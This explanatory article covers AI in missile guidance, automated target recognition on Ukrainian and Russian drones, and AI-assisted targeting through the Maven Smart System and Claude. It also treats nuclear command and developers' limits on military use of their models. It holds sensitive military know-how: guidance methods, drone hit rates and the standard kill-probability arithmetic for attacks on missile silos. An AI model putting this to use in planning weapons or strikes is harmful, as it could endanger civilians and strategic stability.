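# AI in missile guidance and nuclear strategy, and why developers restrict such uses

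## Missiles, nuclear command and the kinds of AI involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) can steer a missile, and it can help officers in a headquarters choose what to strike or match interceptors to incoming missiles. In the nuclear command system, it can help detect an attack, draw up war plans and brief a leader. Some of this is old. In the late 1950s the United States already had SAGE, one of the first computer networks, which linked the centres that controlled its fighters and anti-aircraft missiles (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). The newer part is software that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, especially the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have built since about 2020. Those companies can refuse customers, and have done so over some military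 uses.

### Three places for AI

It helps to sort these uses by where the software sits: in the weapon, around it, or above it.

AI in the weapon itself is used for guidance, which means steering the weapon to a target that someone has already chosen. A homing missile has a seeker (a radar, infrared sensor or camera) in its nose. Software compares the seeker's signal with the signature of the intended target and corrects the missile's course. If an officer fires the missile at a particular ship, the software has to steer it to that ship and not to a ferry beside it.

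Outside the weapon itself, AI can be used in targeting (finding, choosing and approving what to strike), battle management (tracking forces and assigning weapons to targets) and missile defence, where computers calculate an incoming missile's path and direct an interceptor at it. One targeting system can supply targets to many weapons, so an error in it can be repeated throughout a campaign.

At the command level, software can support nuclear warning, planning and advice to leaders. It affects what a few people believe while they decide whether to fire, but it does not fire weapons itself.

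These categories overlap. The satellites that warn of a nuclear attack also give missile defences their first notice of a launch. But the division matters in practice, and lawmakers already make similar distinctions. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill in July 2026 that exempts missile defence but would otherwise require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. For five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI.

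### Deterrence and the system behind it

Nuclear strategy rests on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat is believable only if the state has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce, which means striking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, threatens that ability. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority, includes an example from Greg Weaver, a former official on the US Joint Staff, of a plan to hit Russian missile silos that planners would revise whenever Russia built or dismantled some. As one side gets better at counterforce, the other can rely less on striking second and has more reason to fire early in a crisis. The United States protects its ability to retaliate by spreading its warheads over a "triad" of intercontinental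 ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Silos can't move, but submarines at sea are hard to find and bombers can leave their bases.

Retaliation also requires that the order reach the forces. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use. The American version has more than 250 components, which Cortino and Murphy describe as a patchwork that grew over decades. Under its "always/never" rule, the forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) lists five functions for NC3: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and managing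 them, which covers training and maintenance. "Putting AI into NC3" could therefore mean using it to schedule maintenance or to advise a president who has minutes to decide.

### From a satellite to a launch crew

Only the president can order the United States to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. In a surprise missile attack, by Knight-Boyle's account, events would run roughly as follows.

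1. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and pass it to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.
2. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report how confident they are that the attack is real. Ground radars can pick up an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch. Radar and infrared work on different physical principles, so a fault that fools one sensor is unlikely to fool the other.
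3. Officers open an emergency conference and bring in steadily more senior people. If the attack looks massive, they would probably add the president immediately. The head of STRATCOM would probably brief the options.
4. The president chooses from a "black book" of prepared strikes, which a military aide carries in a briefcase known as the football. The president may also wait, or ask for something new. STRATCOM's planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly; a crisis would leave them no time to build one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives.
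5. The president reads out a code from a card, the "biscuit". The code launches nothing; it proves who is speaking. The command center then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and can send it within a minute.
6. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes. ICBM crews enter the number of the strike plan and unlock the missiles, and the launch depends on a vote among the crews of a squadron. Submarines would need about 15 minutes before their missiles were ready.

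Silo-based missiles are much quicker. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command expert quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2024), put the interval for the Minuteman ICBM at two minutes.

A long-range missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast might take half that. To launch the silo-based missiles before the warheads land, everyone in the chain has to finish within that time, and radar confirms an ICBM only after a third of it has passed. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. These figures are approximate and describe the worst case. A president does not have to respond on warning alone, because submarines may well survive the attack and bombers can take off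 earlier in a crisis. A war that grew out of a regional conflict would also probably leave more time to think.

Still, those ten minutes explain much of the interest in AI at this level and much of the fear of it. Software that sorted sensor data faster would give a president more time to think, but if it sorted the data wrongly, people would have very little time to notice.

### Narrow models and frontier models

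Two quite different technologies share the name AI, and a good deal of public confusion comes from treating them as one.

Narrow machine learning produces a system for a single task. To build an image classifier for a seeker, engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures of objects such as destroyers, tankers and fishing boats, then adjust the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The finished classifier gives each image a score for every category on a fixed list. It cannot explain a plan or answer a question. If an image contains something not on the list, an ordinary classifier still divides its scores among the categories it has, which is one source of error. The classifier is small enough to run many times a second on a processor inside the missile, with no radio link.

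A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usually a large language model. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text on a very large body of writing and code, then train it further to follow instructions. It can summarise reports, write software, interpret images and compare plans. Developers can also connect it to other programs and let it carry out long tasks step by step as an agent. It normally runs on data-centre hardware, may take seconds or minutes to answer, and can give different answers to the same question. Testers can run a classifier on ten thousand images and count the mistakes, but they have no comparable way to test everything that someone might ask of a frontier model.

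A missile's seeker suits narrow machine learning because it has a fixed task and needs speed and low power. Both narrow and frontier models can support the people who use the weapon. A classifier can pick out vehicles in drone footage, while a frontier model can condense intelligence reports or draft a strike plan for an officer to check. In nuclear command, warning relies mainly on sensor data, and US systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches, as Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). A frontier model would be better suited to planning and advice, which consist largely of text and argument.

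Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some nuclear projects continue. Still, STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, counts integrating AI among his current modernisation tasks, Defense Daily reported in *STRATCOM*.

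Engineering constraints determine which kind of AI is used where, and these can change. Smaller models of the same kind as frontier models already run on portable computers. A frontier model could also influence a weapon without being inside it, by writing the guidance code or, as an agent, by sending orders to a group of drones. But evidence about language models rarely applies to image classifiers, or the reverse. If a language model behaves recklessly in a war game, that is not a reason to reject an image classifier in an anti-ship missile. Nor does a long record of accurate homing missiles support using a language model as a presidential adviser. A company's ban on using its chatbot in weapons also doesn't affect a missile manufacturer that trains its own classifier.

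### In, on and out of the loop

People debating military AI often picture a person in a "loop" of decision and action, and they usually refer to a US Department of Defense directive. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets on its own, but an operator can step in and stop it.

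The word "loop" does not occur in those definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons matches them to the popular terms:

| Popular term | Category in the directive | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects the target before the weapon engages it |
| Human on the loop | Human-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can halt an engagement that otherwise goes ahead |
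| Human out of the loop | Autonomous | Activates the weapon, then takes no further part |

A "fire and forget" missile, which homes on its target with nobody steering, counts as "in the loop" because a person chose the target. This classification depends on the crew launching the missile so that, as far as possible, only the chosen target is within the seeker's view when it switches on. A weapon with a human "on the loop" still counts as autonomous. The 2012 directive let the armed forces use such supervised weapons without a special senior review to defend crewed bases and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided that the weapons did not select people as targets.

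The Pentagon does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, though many people believe it does. The think tank CSIS made this point in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who ran the policy, repeated it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", testing and, for most autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. It replaced the 2012 directive and kept its definition of an autonomous weapon system, except that it dropped the word "human" before "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed the omission, which changes little so long as an operator is a person, as the 2012 glossary specified.

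Part of the confusion comes from nuclear weapons, over which the US government has promised to keep a human "in the loop" and most other nuclear-armed states have made looser pledges of human control. These states have not agreed on what that control involves, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

### Who wants what

The Pentagon is the main buyer of the AI discussed here, and it wants more autonomy soon. Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), with a staff of 41,000, deters strategic attack, sets requirements for the nuclear forces and for nuclear command,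 control and communications (NC3), and would carry out a strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The other nuclear-armed states are Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal. American officials cite rivals' progress as a reason to keep up.

The frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all worked closely with the US military, as Biddle showed in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) from records that his outlet, The Intercept, sued to obtain. Palantir and Anduril are instead defence software firms, with armed forces as core customers. Palantir sells programs that combine data from many sources into one picture for commanders, while Anduril makes drones, sensors and interceptors and the software that connects them. Both firms'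 products can have a frontier model built in.

The developers object to particular military uses of their models, not to all military work. They built the models and think they understand their failures better than the buyer does. OpenAI's Pentagon contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, which bars it from defence work. The designation was still before the courts in November 2026, when the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reviewed the case in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon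 objects that a supplier's rules could hamper a military operation. Some members of Congress would rather settle the matter by law than leave it to the Pentagon or the developers.

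## How AI guides a missile, and why accuracy matters to nuclear strategy

Missiles steered themselves for decades before they used machine learning, and the principle has stayed much the same. The missile carries a record of where it should be or what it should find, and software compares this record with a sensor's measurement to correct the missile's course. The record is a planned path or a map in older weapons, and a neural network trained on footage of enemy vehicles in some newer ones.

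### From planned paths to pictures of the ground

Inertial navigation needs no signal from outside the missile, so an enemy can't jam it. Instruments on board measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer adds these up to estimate the missile's position, compares the estimate with the planned path and adjusts the steering. Each measurement contains a small error, and the errors accumulate, so the estimate becomes less accurate as the flight goes on. This affects a ballistic missile less, because its engines burn for only a few minutes and the warhead then coasts to the target. A cruise missile flies like an aircraft, often for hours, and can end up well off course.

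The first American cruise missile to enter service, the Matador of 1952, relied on ground controllers who tracked it by radar and steered it by radio. It typically missed by 500 to 800 metres, which a nuclear warhead could make up for, and it could not fly beyond radio range. Its successor, the Mace, scanned the ground with radar and compared the result with radar maps stored on board. This guidance system was hard to jam and did not need ground controllers, but it worked only where the Air Force had maps.

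Terrain contour matching developed from this idea. The missile's radar measures how the ground rises and falls beneath it, and a computer looks for the same pattern on a stored contour map. The best match shows how far the inertial estimate has drifted. The AGM-86B, a nuclear cruise missile that American bombers have carried since 1982, works this way. Flat desert and open water have no pattern to match, so planners have to route the missile over ground that rises and falls enough.

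Scene matching compares a camera image of the ground with a stored picture and can locate the missile more precisely. Conventional versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile use it late in the flight. The ground must still look as it did in the picture, so snow, smoke or demolished buildings can spoil the match.

Satellite navigation later made much of this easier, but its signals are so weak by the time they reach the ground that a jammer can drown them out. A false signal can also mislead the receiver. One answer is to improve the satellite navigation. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers credit such an upgrade for the better accuracy of Russian bombs that year. Better accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a weapon has acquired AI.

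Another solution, used by Ukraine's long-range drones, is to return to maps and pictures with better software. A drone's flight path usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. The drone's computer compares what its sensors pick up with stored satellite and terrain data. The software matches features such as roads, rivers and the contours of the landscape, according to a Ukrainian defence ministry account summarised by Euromaidan Press (2026). The Lyutyi, the best-known of these drones at the time of the CSIS study, was reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It was not fully autonomous, and its operators flew most of the final approach by hand.

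### Recognising a target

Map and scene matching guide a weapon to a location. If the target is a truck that has since driven away, the weapon needs automatic target recognition, software that identifies a type of object in sensor data without a person looking at it.

CSIS describes three steps. The software first scans camera images or other sensor data for anything of interest. It then classifies what it finds, for example as a vehicle, a person or a building. Finally, it tracks the object's position and predicts where it will go next. The same recognition software can produce a box on an operator's screen or a steering command. Ukrainian systems used to recognise targets at about 300 metres. By the time of the study, they averaged 1 kilometre in combat and reached 2 kilometres in ideal conditions.

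Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade ordinary cameras and infrared sensors, and radar and acoustic sensors have limits of their own. Dense towns confuse both target-recognition software and trained operators. Both armies use inflatable tanks and dummy artillery as decoys. CSIS lists decoys among the main problems for target recognition, but it also counts detecting them among AI's advantages. Both can be true if the advantage is temporary. A model trained on last month's decoys may spot them better than a tired soldier does but still miss the next design, so Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models on new footage.

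Guidance software can label an object correctly and still lead to a bad strike. One Ukrainian kit, made by the company ZIR System, sorts objects into categories including infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. The label "minivan" doesn't show whether the van is carrying ammunition or a family. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, says such software compares camera images with stored examples and steers accordingly, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

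The question is more pressing with loitering munitions, which fly over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. The Hornet, which Ukraine uses against supply routes well behind the front, has a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of defence reference works, that Ukrainian forces had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Janes weapons expert Nick Brown as saying that the system was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. He said Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area and leave the AI to direct them onto targets as they find them.

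If nobody selects those targets, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Yet Ukraine's Ministry of Defence writes in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that a human still makes the decision to strike. This could mean that an operator approves each target over a video link, or that an officer makes the decision by sending a Hornet to a given road. Brown's description doesn't make clear which is the case.

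Russia is moving in the same direction. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Some Russian designs can find, select and hit a target with no operator. An expert told UNN that there is a practical reason to keep an operator, because an error during a 200-kilometre flight without one could turn the drone against friendly troops or civilians.

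### When jamming cuts the link

The most common use of learned guidance in Ukraine is much more modest. A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft packed with explosives, by watching video from its camera. The radio link often fails near the target because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. Even when the link holds, the video may arrive two or three seconds late, which is too late to hit a fast-moving vehicle.

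With terminal guidance, the pilot finds the target on the screen and locks on to it from outside the jammed zone. The software then tracks the target's image from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it. This needs no radio link because the camera and computer are both on board. Since a person chose the target, this is guidance in the strict sense, comparable to a "fire and forget" missile.

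The division of labour between pilot and software is not always so clear. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that his system is also trained to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he places his mark two or three kilometres short of a car, the software adjusts to the car by itself. This is convenient when there is only one car on the road, but if there are two, the software may be partly choosing which one to hit.

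Pilots disagree about how well the guidance works. Mex said that without it he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Bohdan, a pilot in another brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly against vehicles on uneven ground. Even when a drone locks onto a tank, it may not hit the tank's weak point. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the vehicle somewhere.

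Ukraine has adopted the technology quickly, from a very low base. It bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it acquired that year. In March, Breaking Defense (2025) cited an estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. Short-range FPV drones got it on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, according to Trench Art, a publication on the war.

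### How often the weapons hit

Most published hit rates come from people who build, buy or use the weapons. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. CSIS puts the rate with autonomous guidance at 70 to 80 percent, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews rather than a controlled comparison, and the gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill. The rate would at least triple for an average pilot but come closer to doubling for a skilled one.

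The baseline hit rate for manually controlled drones is uncertain. An unnamed official cited in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* put it at 30 to 50 percent in 2024, but CSIS gives that range for the best pilots.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a terminal-guidance module, claimed a two- to fourfold gain to Litnarovych, a writer for UNITED24 Media. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone* gives the company's claim as a two- to fivefold gain. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reported that the first ten test launches with the module all hit. Ten launches is a small sample, since a system that hits 75% of the time would hit ten out of ten in about one of every 18 such series.

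The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine ran a more informative trial in 2026 with Brave1, the government's defence-innovation cluster. Drones from seven manufacturers each had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. To pass, a manufacturer needed two hits in at most three attempts, and six of the seven passed. This was the first large test of the technology to use the same scenario and criteria for every manufacturer. But the number that passed doesn't measure how often the drones hit, because a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and three attempts are too few to distinguish a 70 percent hit rate from a 90 percent one. The ministry also didn't mention jamming, decoys or bad weather in its announcement. It reported a tenfold rise since January in successful strikes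 with AI guidance, but not how many drones missed.

Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports a success rate above 80 percent for the Hornet, citing a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. The channel has no obvious reason to promote a Ukrainian weapon, though it may want to alarm its own side into improving its defences.

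All these rates leave out drones that never get near a target. Ukraine's General Staff said its forces stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Russian Lancet and Molniya attack drones, about 91 percent, between 29 October and 4 November 2026 (UA.News, *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet"*). This too is one side's claim, and Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) notes that the figure covers only seven days and does not show which defences stopped which drones. If the figure is right, even perfect guidance in the last few hundred metres would have let fewer than one in ten launches succeed.

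### Frontier models in weapons development

None of these weapons needs a frontier model. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets because such models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage.

Large language models are poorly suited to running inside a missile today because they are large, slow and unpredictable. A cruise missile flying at 890 kilometres an hour covers nearly 250 metres every second, so an answer that took two seconds would be based on an image captured almost half a kilometre earlier. Smaller models and faster chips could reduce the size and delay but not the unpredictability, and a language model offers little benefit for a task such as following one truck in a video image.

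Such a model is far more useful to the engineers in the months or years before launch. It can draft and review control software and write tests for it. It can also help build simulations of thousands of missile engagements, and sort the data from real test flights to find out why one went wrong. Speed matters much less here, and people can check the work before anything flies. The risk is different, because a mistake that passes review goes into every missile of that type.

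Weapons testing already uses more specialised AI. Scott's *USN demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A subsonic target* describes a US Navy test in which Shield AI's piloting software flew a target drone, partly to make it imitate an enemy threat more realistically. Missile makers publish little about their engineering methods, so outsiders can't easily tell how much this work uses frontier models.

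Weapons development deserves separate treatment because most rules about AI weapons do not cover it. A model that helps write guidance code does not select targets, so the question of whether a human is in the loop does not apply. A developer's ban on autonomous weapons would not cover work on an ordinary homing missile either. But the model still contributes to the weapon, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to give a guided-missile project this kind of help in the 1940s.

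### Accuracy and the silo

Better accuracy reduces the number of drones needed to destroy a truck, but in nuclear missiles it can change whether a country believes its own weapons would survive an attack.

Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP: the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. A second quantity, the lethal radius, is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. For a missile silo of reinforced concrete it is far smaller than for a city. The standard arms-control formula combines the two:

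kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

The formula assumes that misses scatter evenly in all directions around the aim point and become rarer farther out. If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the ratio is 1 and the kill probability is 1 − 0.5, or 50 percent, as the definition of CEP requires. Halving the CEP raises the ratio to 2 and its square to 4, so the kill probability rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent.

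Increasing a warhead's explosive power is a much less efficient way to destroy a target than improving its accuracy. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive power, so doubling the radius takes about eight times the power.

Applied to 100 silos, with warheads that all work and miss independently of one another, the formula gives these averages:

| CEP compared with lethal radius | Kill probability per warhead | Silos left after one warhead each | Silos left after two each |
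|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 16% | 84 | 71 |
| Equal | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Half as large | 94% | 6 | Fewer than 1 |

A real attack would destroy fewer silos than this. If one missile in five fails, the share destroyed in a single round falls from 94 percent to 75. When two warheads target the same silo, the first explosion may also destroy the second warhead as it arrives.

Accuracy matters most when missiles carry several warheads. The American Peacekeeper, in service from 1986 to 2005, carried ten. If each warhead had a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo, one Peacekeeper would destroy five silos on average. At 94 percent, it would destroy about nine, so the side that fired first could eliminate about nine missiles with one. The other side has the same incentive to strike first if its opponent also keeps multi-warhead missiles in silos. Both governments then have a reason to launch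 on warning of an attack, even if neither wants a war.

Machine learning played no part in reaching such accuracy. The Peacekeeper used inertial guidance, and published estimates put its accuracy at roughly 40 to 90 metres after a flight of thousands of kilometres. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that this precision came about because laboratories, companies and armed services wanted it and won the argument for it, rather than automatically through technical progress. The US Air Force, which planned to strike Soviet missiles, at first pressed for it harder than the Navy did. MacKenzie also examined how a missile's accuracy can be known when test flights do not follow the Arctic routes that a war would require. Uncertainty about a missile's CEP makes all the values in the table uncertain for an attacker.

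In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that the danger to nuclear arsenals has nevertheless grown. The two political scientists had earlier argued, in a passage quoted in a review for ISSF, that the United States could conceivably disarm Russia or China with a first strike. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief on their 2017 article, attributes the growing danger to leaps in weapons accuracy, which undo the protection that concrete provides, and to a revolution in remote sensing, which makes hidden forces easier to find. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons*, their article in an Air Force journal, adds that the technology behind the accuracy is also within reach of Russia, China and Pakistan. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

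Critics accept much of the arithmetic but dispute the conclusions. An attacker needs near-perfect success, because the six missiles that survive in the bottom row of the table could still destroy six cities. No nuclear-armed state with a small arsenal keeps all of it in silos. And if the United States built the forces that Lieber and Press recommend, a frightened opponent could fire more of its missiles at the outset, leaving fewer in the ground to hit.

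The formula also assumes that the attacker knows where the target is. This is true of silos, which satellites have photographed for decades, but not of a submarine on patrol or a missile truck in a forest. A smaller CEP does not help against a target that the attacker has not found. Better guidance would therefore add little to the existing threat to silos, while AI that could track submarines and mobile launchers would threaten the forces that a second strike mainly depends on.

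## How AI is used to choose targets and plan strikes

Finding a target happens mostly at a headquarters, before a missile's own software takes over. People and other programs pick an object out of large amounts of data, decide that it is worth hitting, choose a weapon and give an order. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. The US armed forces now run much of it through the Maven Smart System, a program that Palantir develops for the Pentagon.

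### From a picture to a strike

Satellites and drones take pictures, and other sensors pick up radar and radio signals. Together they collect far more than people can look at. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

Classifiers detect objects in those images. Maven puts a yellow box around each object they detect, and an analyst accepts or corrects the label. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may do better.

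Next, the software fuses sources, combining the detection with other information about the same place, such as an intercepted call or an old report. In 2024 the Maven installation at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, says analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Much of this step is database work, such as establishing that a radar track and a truck in a photograph are the same vehicle. If the program joins two records wrongly, or if one of them is out of date, everyone later in the process sees a single false entry with no visible sign of the error.

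Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes what the staff do with such entries, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. When a commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with the available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each strike. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff use the plan to write orders for individual units.

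Maven speeds up weapon matching by using an algorithm to propose and rank aircraft or other weapons for a strike. Ranking them is ordinary optimisation and needs no language model. The user can compare the options by distance, fuel and time to the target, then order the strike from the same screen, watch it on the sensor feeds and assess the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

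### What language models add

Language models process the classifiers' labels and the surrounding text. Until the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Maven used Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir had brought onto classified networks under a November 2024 partnership. Officers can question the model in plain English instead of building a database search. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book CSIS draws on, that such models can process thousands of detections and find patterns over time. They can also help analysts work out what an enemy intends. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that Maven can search large collections of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

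In an estimate given to Manson, one unnamed intelligence official said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The most detailed example on the record comes from logistics. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that during the Iran war, staff at US Transportation Command built a tool that summarised incoming State Department cables. Another summary, prepared for the commander each morning, listed what had moved and what was late. Producing it took about 15 seconds, compared with hours of work by four or five people before.

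Accounts differ on whether Claude also proposes targets. Defense One calls it an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets. US officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. But The Washington Post's unnamed sources said that Maven with Claude suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

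These accounts may partly describe the same thing. Suppose an officer asks for the most urgent missile launchers in a province, and Claude returns a list of ten from a database. Claude did not create any targets, because every launcher was already in the database. But the officer will probably start at the top of the list, and a launcher left off it may get no attention that day.

### Forty years of demand

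The Pentagon wanted this kind of help long before the technology could provide it. In 1983 its research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade trying to build a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. Most of the software followed rules that programmers wrote after interviewing experts. These rules broke down in situations the experts had not foreseen, and the computers of the time were too slow for machine vision in the field.

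Project Maven began in 2017 with a much smaller aim, which was to find objects in drone video that nobody had time to watch. Its team numbered about 45. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The video analysis tool grew into the Maven Smart System, which had more than 20,000 users by May 2025 and, if Palantir's claimed growth rate is right, roughly 80,000 a year later. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget.

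In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the roughly 2,000-person cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Supporters often cite this result, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, repeats it. The comparison measures speed and output, and an exercise has no real civilians whose deaths would reveal a wrong target.

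Thunderforge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025, uses language models to help plan whole campaigns. Its lead contractor is Scale AI, with Microsoft and Anduril as partners. Planners at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use AI agents to draft plans, test them in simulated wars and allocate forces. Errors in a campaign plan would be harder to spot than a wrong label on a truck, because there is no single correct plan to check it against.

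### Iran and Venezuela

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS count reported by Al-Monitor (2026). Stanley later said publicly that US forces had used Maven to conduct strikes on "13,000 targets in 38 days". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said in March that AI tools could do hours or days of work in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

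Officials have confirmed that Maven supported the strikes and have given the totals. They have not said how many targets Maven proposed, how many Claude had any part in, or how often people rejected a suggestion. CSIS writes that the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. Software alone can't explain that increase, because hitting 1,000 targets also takes enough aircraft, missiles and crews.

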